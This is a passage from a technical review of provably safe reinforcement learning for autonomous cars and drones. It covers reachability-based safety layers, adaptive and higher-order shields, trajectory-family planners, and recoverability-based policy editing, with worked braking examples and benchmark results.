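Suppose the road is wet and allows braking at only 4 m/s². At 15.9 m/s the car travels about 7.9 metres before it brakes and would need another 31.6 metres to stop. That is about 39.5 metres even without tracking error, so the car hits the obstacle at nearly 9 m/s. The program approved this plan because its calculation used only a braking strength of 6 m/s². If the developer assumes 4 m/s² from the start, the guarantee holds on the wet road, but the highest permitted speed falls to 13.4 m/s, even on dry roads.

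### Why the theorem follows

The proof is by induction on the car's decisions. At the start the car is standing in a safe place, so "stay here" is a verified plan. Suppose that at some later decision the car is following a verified plan, meaning one that is safe all the way to a standstill. While the car drives the next two seconds of that plan, the program checks the agent's next choice, starting from the state the car should be in when the two seconds end. If the program finds a safe plan in time, the car switches to it. Otherwise the car continues with the old plan. In both cases the car is following a verified plan at the next decision, so the argument repeats indefinitely.

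This argument doesn't depend on the network or the reward, so it gives the same safety guarantee for a trained policy, a random policy, and a policy that never moves.

The theorem requires the error set to contain every deviation that can occur. Shao and colleagues test only the extremes, and they prove that this finds the largest error for a single actuator that receives a constant acceleration command k. The actuator's error at time t is k multiplied by a factor that depends only on t, so the error is largest when k is at one end of its range. For a whole car, they assume that the largest actuator errors also produce the largest position errors. If a medium speed combined with a medium turn produced a larger position error than any extreme combination, the sampling would miss it. The number of extreme combinations doubles with each added variable, which limits the method to fairly simple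 vehicle models.

### The car and the drone

In the car experiment, the agent had to drive 500 metres along a simulated road with randomly placed obstacles. An agent without the safety layer collided in 40.2% of 20,000 training episodes, while the agent with RTS never collided. Shao and colleagues then tested the trained agents in 500 further episodes, along with a version of RTS that chose from a short list of actions and a hand-tuned planner that used reachable sets but no learning.

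| Driver | Reached the goal | Stopped safely on the way | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS, continuous choice | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RTS, discrete choice | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Learning without a safety layer | 82.4% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Hand-tuned planner with reachable sets | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

All the drivers with a reachability check avoided collisions, whether or not they had learned anything. Learning improved their progress along the road. The discrete version often got stuck because it could not set its speed finely, and the car's turning circle depends on its speed. The check was fast enough, taking about 0.06 of the two seconds available.

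The test was easy compared with road traffic. It was simulated, nothing else moved, and the car's top speed was 18 km/h. Shao and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real vehicles because earlier work had found the car model accurate.

The second experiment sent a drone through a 100-metre tunnel full of obstacles. With RTS, the drone reached the end in 83.4% of runs and stopped safely in the rest. Without RTS, it crashed in every run. It had learned to crash quickly because it lost reward for as long as it was in the tunnel, and a crash ended the episode. RTS prevented this, so the developers did not have to balance the crash penalty against the other rewards.

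### What the interventions reveal

A safety layer can hide a bad policy. The protected car and the protected drone both finished their tests without a collision, but the layer replaced 3.3% of the car's choices and 90.6% of the drone's. The car needs at least 100 seconds, or 50 decisions, to cover 500 metres, so 3.3% amounts to one or two replacements per run. The drone's policy almost always chose a plan that failed the check, so the layer supplied most of the plans that got the drone through the tunnel.

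Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, later ran the same trained drone agent through 100 tunnels. RTS intervened at 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88%, and changed the chosen velocity by 1.22 m/s on average, when the maximum was 5 m/s. Logging the size of corrections as well as their frequency is useful, because a policy that is often slightly wrong needs different treatment from one that flies straight at walls.

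The intervention rate does not measure how often the policy would crash. The check rejects a plan if any part of the enlarged region touches an obstacle, even though the vehicle would usually be elsewhere in that region and would replan before reaching the obstacle. A policy that hardly moves can also have a low rate. Switching the layer off in simulation measures the crash rate more directly, and researchers at the Technical University of Munich did this with agents trained to change lanes.

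### Adding other road users

Shao and colleagues left out moving traffic because no plan is safe against a driver who is trying to cause a crash. The Munich group handles traffic with set-based prediction. A program computes every position another vehicle could occupy, given its physical limits and certain traffic rules, and treats this region as an obstacle that changes with time.

Suppose a car in the left lane is travelling at 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². After two seconds it may have travelled between 44 and 66 metres, a range of 22 metres. After four seconds the range is about 88 metres. A plan to pull out from behind a slow van passes the check only if it avoids the whole range at every moment. The prediction therefore becomes less useful the further ahead it extends, and in dense traffic it can leave no free space.

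A year before RTS, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* let an agent choose between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in its lane. For each option, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The agent cannot choose an option if every trajectory for it enters a predicted region.

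If every option fails, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This is the fail-safe manoeuvre for a motorway, where stopping in the lane is seldom sensible. A safe distance here is

(v_f² − v_l²)/(2 × 11.5) + 0.32v_f,

where v_f is the speed of the car behind and v_l that of the car in front, 11.5 m/s² is the strongest braking and 0.32 seconds is the reaction time. For a car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, the distance is about 37 metres. If neither car could brake harder than 6 m/s², it would be 61 metres.

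The agents trained and drove in recordings of German motorways. In each scene, the agent replaced a recorded car and had to reach that car's final position. Krasowski and colleagues tried two network designs, one plain and one with a memory.

| Agent | Collided | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Plain, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
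| Plain, safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The protected agents caused no collisions in training either. But they reached the goal less often, and Krasowski and colleagues note that they drive more cautiously than people in dense traffic. The collision counts exclude scenes in which another vehicle caused the collision, for instance by hitting the agent's car from behind. Some of these collisions would not have happened on a real road, because the recorded cars could not react to the agent. The exclusion also matches the proof, which shows only that the agent's car doesn't cause a collision.

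Kochdumper and colleagues extended the idea to continuous steering and acceleration. RTS samples alternatives, whereas their program solves an optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the agent's. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, the agent alone collided 10 times and reached its goal 1,907 times. With the safety layer, it never collided and reached its goal 1,925 times. Here the protection didn't make the agent reach its goal less often, perhaps because the layer intervened less often and because runs that would have ended in a crash could continue.

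The same group tested the method on a real scale-model racing car, half a metre long and moving at up to 0.5 m/s. They first recorded the car's movements and chose error bounds wide enough to contain every difference between the recordings and the mathematical model of its motion. The trained policy drove the car into an obstacle without the safety layer, but with the layer the car went round the obstacle and reached the goal.

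### How long the guarantee lasts

In those traffic scenes, Kochdumper and colleagues checked plans only 0.8 seconds ahead. A plan can be safe throughout the checked period and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash afterwards. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres from a stationary lorry, passes a half-second check because it covers only 7.5 metres in that time, but it would need almost 19 metres to stop if it braked at 6 m/s².

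Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, require each plan to end in an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. If the agent's trajectory does not end in such a set, the safety layer replaces it with the closest trajectory that does. The method computes the sets while driving instead of looking them up, so it works for any planning horizon and is fast enough to use during training. Wang and Althoff report that, in tests on recorded motorway traffic, the layer guaranteed safety without making the agent perform worse.

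They also reviewed earlier work on reinforcement learning for cars and found four methods that guarantee safety for an unlimited time, all of which choose from a short list of discrete actions. They write that no earlier method with continuous actions had done so. RTS is arguably an exception, since its plans end at a standstill, but only where all the obstacles are stationary.

### Training with the safety layer or adding it later

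When Krasowski and colleagues tested the Munich lane-changing agents with the safety layer switched off, the agents trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, while those trained without it collided in about 1%. The protected agents had never experienced a dangerous situation or its penalty, so they had not learned to avoid one. A developer who trains with a safety layer therefore has to keep it in the finished car.

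In the opposite experiment, agents that had trained without the layer caused no collisions once it was added, and they reached the goal in 87% of scenes, as often as the better of the two agents trained with it. A policy that learns only in simulation may therefore not need the layer until the car goes on the road. Training with the layer required a third as many steps, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

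Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using a safety layer during training. A policy trained without one may come to rely on unsafe actions, and if a layer added later blocks them, the policy may perform poorly or fail because it never learned an alternative. The lane-changing results only partly support this argument. Agents trained without the layer succeeded somewhat less often once it was added, but training with the layer brought no advantage in the end. A drone experiment by Kochdumper and colleagues supports the argument more strongly. The drone had to follow a set path that ran partly through a forbidden region. The layer always kept it out of the region, but an agent trained with the layer flew more smoothly than one that received it afterwards.

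Training with a layer can hide differences between actions from the agent. In the braking example, if the layer turns every request above 15.9 m/s into 15.9 m/s, requests for 18 and 19 m/s have the same result, and the agent cannot tell from the reward which was better. The problem is most direct in the training that Walter and colleagues study, where the simulator calculates exactly how the reward changes with each action, because part of this information is lost when the layer maps many actions to one. Walter and colleagues adjusted the mapping and the calculation to preserve more of it, and on three control tasks, protected training did at least as well as unprotected training. RTS more simply subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's choice and the replacement.

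### When nobody has a model of the vehicle

RTS needs equations that describe how the vehicle moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) replaces these equations with recorded data in a method called the Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL). BRSL treats the vehicle, as well as the policy, as a black box.

Before training, the vehicle carries out random commands in an empty space for 500 time steps. To predict the next state, BRSL fits a linear model to these data around the current state and command. It then enlarges the prediction by the range of the model's errors on the data, by the noise, and by a margin for situations that lie between the data points. In each dimension, this last margin is ±Lδ/2, where L limits how sharply the vehicle's response can change and δ is the greatest distance from any possible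 situation to the nearest recorded one. If L is 2 and δ is 0.1, the margin is ±0.1 at every step.

If the resulting region overlaps an obstacle, BRSL calculates which direction to change each command to move the region away, and adjusts the commands step by step. The safety argument is the same as for RTS. Each accepted plan ends with the vehicle stopped, and if the adjustment fails, the vehicle falls back on its last safe plan.

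In simulations of four vehicles, none of them a car, BRSL had no collisions. With BRSL, a small wheeled robot reached its goal in 57% of runs, compared with 52% for RTS and 42% for an unprotected agent, which collided in 48%. The most informative test used a six-rotor drone in wind. Selim and colleagues write that RTS avoided collisions, but their table lists a 2% collision rate for it here. This is probably because RTS's error set didn't allow for the wind, whereas BRSL's data came from flights in the same wind. If so, the drone is a real example of the wet-road problem, in which the theorem is correct but one of its premises is false.

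BRSL has a similar weakness. L and δ can't be observed directly in a black box, so Selim and colleagues estimate L from the recorded data, and the estimate would miss a sharper response between two data points. They found 500 steps sufficient in practice but did not establish how many a guarantee requires. BRSL also checks positions only ten times a second, so a drone flying at 5 m/s moves half a metre between checks.

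### Shields that learn and shields that limit force

Much of the newer work uses the word "shield" for a safety layer with a proof. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address the cost of cautious assumptions. Their first example is a train that must stop before a point e. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where x is its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking strength and T the time until the next decision. The left side is the point where the train would come to rest if it accelerated until the next decision and then braked. An expert proves once, with the help of proof software, that a controller obeying this rule never passes e.

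In the adaptive version, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on θ and φ, which the train tightens by measuring how it responds to commands. For the car approaching an obstacle 30 metres away, such a shield might first assume braking of 4 m/s² and allow 13.4 m/s, then allow 15.9 m/s once measurements had established braking of 6 m/s². The expert must also show that tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive, so that a state that was safe under the old bounds remains safe under the new ones.

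The measurements contain random noise, so a bound may be wrong with some small probability, and the guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Applying old measurements to new places is also risky, since measurements from a dry stretch of road are a poor guide to an icy one further on. For a track of varying slope, Feng and colleagues handle this by assuming that the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre. The uncertainty of a measurement then grows by k for every metre the train moves away from where it was taken.

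*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields so that they can limit speed, acceleration and jerk as well as position, because hard braking can injure passengers even if the car hits nothing. It treats driving as a game in which the controller picks a move and the environment picks the worst disturbance allowed. The shield forbids every move after which the environment could eventually force a violation, and permits all others.

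A shield needs some memory to limit acceleration, because acceleration depends on a sequence of positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a limit on the k-th derivative of position requires a memory of k past positions, and that fewer are not always enough. Lower limits also create more situations in which the shield cannot keep the car safe. If the car in the braking example must brake at no more than 3 m/s² to keep its passengers comfortable, its highest safe speed falls from 15.9 to 11.8 m/s.

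These shields have so far controlled only simple cars on a grid. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, a method that rules out bad speeds before it considers acceleration and jerk computed a shield in 24 seconds, while the more direct method did not finish within the one-minute time limit. With looser constraints on the same grid, which left fewer cases to rule out early, both methods ran out of time.

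### What the proofs assume and who disputes it

Each guarantee is conditional, and much of the criticism comes from researchers who were building a competing method.

| Method | Main assumptions | Objections and known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| RTS | An accurate vehicle model, an error set that contains every deviation, stationary obstacles | Kochdumper and colleagues: sampling can miss a safe plan that exists |
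| Lane changing with set-based prediction | Other vehicles stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules | Krasowski and colleagues themselves: limits that are too narrow make the car unsafe, and limits that are too wide make it overcautious |
| Closest safe action | Measured bounds on noise and sensor error, the same limits on other vehicles | Wang and Althoff: the driving guarantee ends with the planning horizon |
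| BRSL | Valid values of L and δ, bounded noise, stationary obstacles, perfect sensing | Selim and colleagues themselves: the number of samples needed grows steeply with the complexity of the vehicle |
| Adaptive shield | Equations of the right form, noise of a known size | Its builders accept a small chance of error |
| Higher-order shield | A finite grid, bounded disturbances | The computation grows steeply with the number of positions and derivatives |

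The objection to RTS's sampling is more about performance than safety, since a vehicle that finds no safe plan brakes. Objections to how other drivers' behaviour is predicted are more serious. Wang and Althoff reject methods that check a plan only against the most likely behaviour of other drivers, because the guarantee fails if a driver does anything else. They also consider it impractical to assume the worst of every driver over a long horizon. They compromise by ruling out movements that break traffic rules, which keeps the predicted regions small enough to drive between. But the proof then doesn't cover a driver going the wrong way down a motorway. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, involves a similar compromise.

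Sensing is a weak point that more mathematics cannot fix. Shao and colleagues assume that the vehicle detects every obstacle within a certain distance, and Selim and colleagues assume that it does so instantly and without error. Kochdumper and colleagues allow for errors in the measured state of the car, but if the cameras miss a pedestrian altogether, the calculation omits that pedestrian, and a plan that runs them over can pass the check.

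Krasowski adds that safety is hard to define correctly. "Never collide" needs no explanation, but safe driving also means obeying traffic rules, many of which are difficult to state mathematically. If the definition is too cautious, standing still may be the only action that a program can prove safe at a busy junction.

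## Experiments that show the limits of restricting trajectories

Getting stuck is the most obvious drawback of restricting a policy, but there are others. The trajectory family may lack the manoeuvre the car needs, and its plans may fail too rarely for the policy to learn from failures. A policy that relies on a safety layer may be dangerous without it. A policy that explores freely in simulation may also drive better than a restricted one.

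### When the needed manoeuvre is missing

Sun and colleagues measured how much a short list of trajectories lowers a planner's score. They trained Hydra-MDP, an earlier planner that scores every trajectory in a list, with lists of different lengths. On the second version of NAVSIM, its score rose from 85.0 with 1,024 trajectories to 86.8 with 8,192 and 87.4 with 16,384. Each doubling added between 0.45 and 0.78 points, with no sign of the gains levelling off. With 32,768 trajectories, training needed more than the graphics card's 48 gigabytes of memory.

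Their own planner, SparseDriveV2, avoids the limit by keeping separate lists of paths and speed profiles. A path is a curve of up to 50 metres with a point at every metre. A speed profile is a list of eight average speeds, one for each half-second. To combine the two, a program adds up the distance travelled and finds the point that far along the path. On a lane-change path, a car doing a steady 8 m/s is 16 metres along after two seconds, and one doing 4 m/s is 8 metres along.

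The network scores the paths and the speed profiles separately and keeps the best 128 paths and 64 profiles. A second round cuts these to 20 of each, and the network then scores the 400 combinations as whole trajectories. It needs this last step because a sharp turn and a high speed can each suit the scene but be dangerous together. When Sun and colleagues removed the part that compares each combined trajectory with the scene, the score fell by 0.2 points, or by 2.2 points in a version that reads the camera images more simply.

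They also varied the length of both lists:

| Paths | Speed profiles | Trajectories | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 128 | 65,536 | 88.7 |
| 512 | 256 | 131,072 | 89.2 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 131,072 | 89.5 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 262,144 | 90.1 |

Combining the lists of paths and speed profiles can produce trajectories that nobody in the recordings drove, such as a swerve from one recording at the speeds of an emergency stop from another. But if no recorded path swerves sharply enough, changing the speed profile can't make up for it. Clustering can make this gap worse. Sun and colleagues' method replaces each group of similar paths with their average, which may erase a few emergency swerves grouped with ordinary lane changes.

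*DriveAnchor* describes a selection method that should keep more of the unusual trajectories. A program builds a list from more than 100 million recorded frames by repeatedly adding the trajectory farthest from those already chosen. Its developers, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, acknowledge that the list may still cover rare manoeuvres and unfamiliar road layouts poorly, because it depends on the source data.

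One remedy is to let a network alter the entries, as in DriveAnchor, where the network shifts each entry to suit the scene. An additional module moves the entries towards a requested corridor, a region of road with a designated exit. With this module, the average score over 25 simulated lane-changing runs rose from 77.2 to 82.1, which is encouraging, although the sample is small.

Another remedy is to add trajectories made for the scene. Chai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AnchDrive*, combine four generated trajectories with a small fixed set, 20 in total, and refine them with a diffusion model. AnchDrive scored 85.5 on NAVSIM's second version, 8.9 points more than VADv2, a planner with 8,192 fixed trajectories. Most of that lead probably has another cause, since AnchDrive's image network is more than four times as large as VADv2's. Hydra-MDP++, which has the same image network as AnchDrive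 and a large set of fixed trajectories, scored 85.1. Without the generated trajectories, AnchDrive scored 84.5, so they added about one point.

SparseDriveV2 selects from a fixed list of trajectories instead of generating them and uses the smaller image network, yet it scored 86.7 under what appears to be the same scoring code. (The 90.1 in the table comes from a later, corrected version of the code.) On this benchmark, a dense enough fixed list does at least as well as generated proposals. However, an average over thousands of mostly ordinary scenes can be high even if the list lacks an emergency manoeuvre. In the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, SparseDriveV2 completed 70% of routes overall, 75% of those that called for emergency braking, and half of those where it had to give way. Gaps in the list could explain these failures, but so could poor trajectory scoring or perception.

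### When almost every plan scores well

A policy trained on human driving outputs mostly good plans, but reinforcement learning also needs bad ones for comparison. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ExploreVLA* with a network that outputs a trajectory based on camera images and a text instruction. The network also predicts future camera images and the distance to everything in them.

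After imitation learning, they trained the policy by the same group method as DreamerAD, which favours trajectories with above-average rewards. The basic reward is PDMS, the NAVSIM score between 0 and 1. To encourage exploration, Sheng and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar trajectories:

R = PDMS + λb if PDMS is above a threshold, and R = PDMS otherwise.

λ sets the strength of the bonus, and b, also between 0 and 1, measures how uncertain the network's predictions of the images that would follow are. The network divides each future image into patches and gives a probability to every possible content of a patch. The more evenly it spreads these probabilities, the higher b is. Because the network learned from expert driving, its predictions should be uncertain for the results of anything experts seldom do. The threshold keeps the agent from earning a bonus for an unfamiliar crash.

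About 99% of the sampled trajectories had a PDMS above 0.6. Thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 therefore excluded almost none of them, and the trained policies scored nearly the same (90.25, 90.21 and 90.22 out of 100). A threshold of 0.9 gave a score of 90.36. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the 0.9 threshold starting to separate safe from unsafe exploration.

The PDMS formula suggests a different explanation. NAVSIM's time-to-collision check is pass or fail, and a plan that fails it scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. Plans that cause a collision or leave the road score even lower. Nearly all plans that score above 0.6 have therefore passed every safety check. To exceed 0.9, a plan must also be comfortable and have a progress score above 0.76, so the higher threshold mostly removes slow or uncomfortable plans.

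In the test scenes, the policy left the drivable area almost 4% of the time before reinforcement learning, and every such plan scores zero. The 99% figure probably describes the training scenes, in which case the policy failed more often in new scenes than in those it could learn from.

| Reward in the second stage | NAVSIM score | Staying on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 88.50 | 96.25 |
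| Exploration bonus only | 88.53 | 96.30 |
| PDMS only | 90.19 | 97.78 |
| Both | 90.36 | 97.88 |

The ordinary reward raised the score by 1.69 points, and the bonus added another 0.17. With one result per variant, a difference that small could be luck.

The bonus also gives the agent little incentive to try emergency braking, because it rewards changes of speed much less than changes of direction. Sheng and colleagues altered the expert's trajectory in 1,000 scenes on straight roads. Changing the speed moved the trajectory 5.8 metres on average and earned a bonus of 0.04, while changing the direction moved it only 2.2 metres but earned 0.29. They count this as a success, since driving the same path at another speed is hardly a new strategy. They also acknowledge that their policy never drives in a closed loop during training, so it gets few chances to learn how to recover from its own errors.

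DriveAnchor's training produces far more failures because it starts from random entries in the whole list instead of the policy's best guesses. Before reward training, 56.5% of the resulting plans hit a stationary object or the road's edge within eight seconds. The reward is also graded, so a plan that collides later earns more. Each plan has 80 points, and the reward is the number of the point at which the first collision occurs, or 81 if there is none. The program tries shifting each plan along the lines that join it to its nearest neighbours on the list, and training moves the network's output in the directions that raised the reward. After reward training, the share of colliding plans fell to 7.2%.

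The effect on closed-loop driving was much smaller. In 21,082 of Meituan's closed-loop tests, the pass rate rose from 44.8% to 45.8%. The retrained planner passed 969 tests that the original had failed, but failed 754 that the original had passed. A selector that runs after the planner already rejects plans that hit stationary objects, so the training probably removed many plans that the car would never have driven. The reward also ignores moving traffic.

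### Policies that depend on their safety layer

When tested without a safety layer, the Munich lane-changing agents that had trained with one collided in about a quarter of scenes, compared with about 1% for those that had trained without one. This difference matters even if the developer never intends to remove the layer, because the layer can fail. At those collision rates, if a fault disabled the layer in 1% of scenes, the agents trained with it would crash in about 0.25% of all scenes and the agents trained without it in about 0.01%. The layer would have to work in more than 96% of scenes for the agents trained with it to be as safe as the others are with no layer. These rates come from one simulated motorway task with three possible actions, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere. A false assumption has much the same effect as a fault. If the layer is designed for dry roads and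 the road is wet, or if it doesn't account for a pedestrian, avoiding a collision depends on the policy alone.

The road experience with DriveAnchor is evidence about the network and its checks together, so it doesn't show how safe the network is by itself. Meituan has installed the system in thousands of vehicles, which have covered millions of kilometres. In the production version, the selector rejects candidates that fail its checks for collisions and feasible motion, and a rule-based planner takes over if no candidate passes. For its demonstration videos, the company left out the rule-based planner but kept the selector.

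The best solution to this problem is to train the policy in simulation without the layer, then add the layer before the car goes on the road. This worked well for the Munich agents. The approach depends on letting the agent crash in simulation, so it is unclear whether the agent needs any restriction there.

### Whether simulated crashes make restriction unnecessary

Restricting trajectories can worsen a policy's performance. The RTS car that chose from a discrete set of plans stopped short of its goal in 12% of test runs, and CIMRL got stuck much less often when it had more plans to choose from.

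He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveZero*, dropped the trajectory family during exploration. At the carmaker Xiaomi, they trained a "teacher" policy from scratch by trial and error. Five times a second, the teacher decides how fast to change the car's acceleration and how fast to turn its front wheels, within physical limits. It receives the exact positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. Because the simulator did not have to generate camera images, it could run 196,608 worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. In 21 hours the teacher took about 52 billion steps, or about 330 years of driving.

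The simulator also made emergency braking, a rare danger, common. It marked 3% of the vehicles ahead of the car as candidates, and each candidate had a 5% chance of braking hard at every step. This is one of the remedies Liu and Feng suggest for the curse of rarity.

Simulated training on this scale gives the teacher plenty of crashes to learn from now, but they would become rare again if it improved enough. If it collides in 1% of runs, roughly its rate in later tests, each update of its weights draws on about 2,000 collisions. At one collision in a million runs, it would average only one collision every five updates.

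He and colleagues tested the teacher on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded traffic, and compared it with a replay of the human driver. When the other vehicles also followed the recording, the teacher scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5 on three sets of scenes, against 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0 for the human. When the other vehicles reacted, the teacher's lead grew to between 14 and 20 points. The second comparison is unfair to the human, because a replayed driver can't respond when the traffic behaves differently from the recording.

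A car on the road has to work from sensors, so He and colleagues then trained a "student" that uses only cameras. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's trajectories in about 100,000 recorded scenes and never drove in simulation during its training. It generates 64 proposals and ranks them, so the finished policy does choose from a trajectory family, although its teacher explored without one. The first version of NAVSIM gives these results:

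| Driver | Overall | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Teacher, exact positions | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 |
| Student, cameras only | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| Student, with 237,000 extra simulated scenes | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |

The best student scored higher than the human overall because it made more progress, but the human did better on all three safety measures. Progress counts for five twelfths of the weighted part of the score, so the student's five-point lead in progress added about 2.1 points to that part, more than the 1.1 it lost on time to collision. The student's drivable-area score of 99.4 means it left the road in about 70 of some 12,000 scenes, which the human never did, so a passenger would probably not consider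 its driving better.

In a comparison that used a smaller image network, a student that copied the teacher outscored one that copied human drivers only when He and colleagues also had the teacher drive the same scenes towards other destinations. The student that copied human drivers scored 93.9, while the one that copied the teacher scored 93.6 without the extra destinations and 94.4 with them. Recordings of human driving cannot supply examples of other destinations, since each shows only the route that the driver took.

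The student did much worse in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. It covered 54.5% of its route on average, and 34.6% at the "hard" level. It still beat the earlier systems in the comparison, although it had not been trained in that simulator. Xiaomi has also used the teacher policy to drive a car on a crowded city road, with the car's own perception system supplying the positions.

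Free exploration also allowed the main teacher to run red lights, because its reward contained no penalty for doing so, even though it could see the lights. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues added a penalty, and the violation rate fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations and stopping reduces progress. An agent that explores freely can learn to break any rule that the developers leave out of the reward. A hard constraint on the plan, like the ones Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, could forbid crossing the stop line on red whatever the reward contains.

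These results suggest that a simulated agent can learn to drive well without being restricted to a family of trajectories. The restriction is easier to justify where mistakes can do serious harm, as on a real road, or where unusual plans make the simulator fail, as happened with the world model in DreamerAD.

### Restricting where a policy may change

A developer whose policy already drives well most of the time can instead limit the situations in which further training may change it. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) defines two sets of situations, or states. The policy's feasible set contains every state from which the existing policy would stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions could bring the car safely back into it.

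Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. Its policy never brakes harder than 4 m/s², but the car can brake at 8 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop under the policy and 25 metres at full braking. If the lorry is more than 50 metres away, the state is feasible. Between 25 and 50 metres it is recoverable, and below 25 metres the car cannot stop in time. From 40 metres, braking fully for 10 metres slows the car to 15.5 m/s with 30 metres left, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop under the policy, so the policy can take over again.

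The edited policy is

π_edited(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s),

where π is the original policy, whose weights stay fixed, δ is a learned correction and g is a gate with the value 0 or 1. The gate opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when it is back in the feasible set. While it is closed, the car drives exactly as before. Removing the correction altogether restores the original policy, so this method avoids the dependence seen in the Munich agents.

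In principle, a program can compute both sets iteratively. To find the feasible set, it starts with every state in which the car is currently safe and repeatedly removes those from which the policy's next step leaves the set. To find the recoverable set, it starts from the feasible set and adds states from which one safe action leads back, then states from which two safe actions do, and so on. Each state receives the value G = βᵀ, where T is the fewest steps needed to return to the feasible set and β is slightly below 1. Training the correction to maximise G therefore produces the quickest recovery.

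Guan and Li prove that the car never enters an unsafe state as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that the program knows both sets exactly and that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the car's action fully determine the next state. Other drivers make determinism doubtful, because two situations that look identical to the car can develop differently.

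The working version also has only estimates of both sets, which neural networks produce from simulated runs of limited length. A state that leads to a crash just after a run ends therefore counts as safe. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and the estimate of G is at least 0.1, and it closes when feasibility rises above 0.9. In the theory, any G above zero means recovery is certain, but the learned estimate averages over successful and failed attempts, so a value of 0.1 may mean recovery usually fails.

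In one test scene, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car that pulled out from the side. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, mainly by speeding up, and passed the other car with 0.53 metres to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, it crashed. The method counts only collisions and leaving the road as unsafe, so it does not penalise speeding up on the approach to a red light.

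Guan and Li then ran 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. For comparison, they retrained all of the original policy's weights with conventional reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenes.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited within the recoverable set | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| All weights retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 |

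Guan and Li's headline figure, a 48% reduction in safety incidents, counts only the 117 repaired scenarios. Subtracting the 13 new failures gives a net reduction of 43%. Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but caused far more new failures. Its training data contained only scenes in which the original policy had failed, and adding ordinary scenes might have reduced the number of new failures.

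The gate's behaviour roughly indicates how far the learned sets are from exact ones. It opened in about 85 of the scenarios that the original policy had driven safely. With exact sets, it would open in these scenarios only if a crash would have happened after the scenario ended. It also opened in 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, but the car stayed safe in only 117 of those 202. In the other 42 unsafe scenarios it never opened, either because the network misclassified the danger as ordinary driving or because it classified recovery as impossible.

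## Simulation searches for a finished policy's failures

Guan and Li's method repairs a policy's behavior in scenes where it has already failed, so testers have to find those scenes first. They do this mostly in simulation, where they control what happens around the car. Varying only two or three factors gives results that are easy to interpret but misses every failure that depends on other factors. Testers can find much stranger failures by varying everything at every moment, but many of these are too unlikely to matter or impossible for the car to avoid.

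### Scenario families

A scenario family is a traffic situation with a few adjustable parameters. A cut-in, for example, may have two parameters, the gap at which another vehicle pulls in ahead and that vehicle's speed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls the description in words a functional scenario and the version with parameter ranges a logical scenario.

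Suppose a vehicle cuts in front of the car, driving Δ m/s slower and holding its speed, and the policy brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. The car hits it if the gap in metres is less than 0.5Δ + Δ²/12. The car therefore needs a gap of 6 metres when the speed difference is 6 m/s, and 18 metres when it is 12 m/s. A tester who knows nothing about the policy's braking can find this boundary by simulating 20 gaps at each of 20 speed differences, which takes 400 runs. The tester can repeat any of the collisions from its gap and speed difference.

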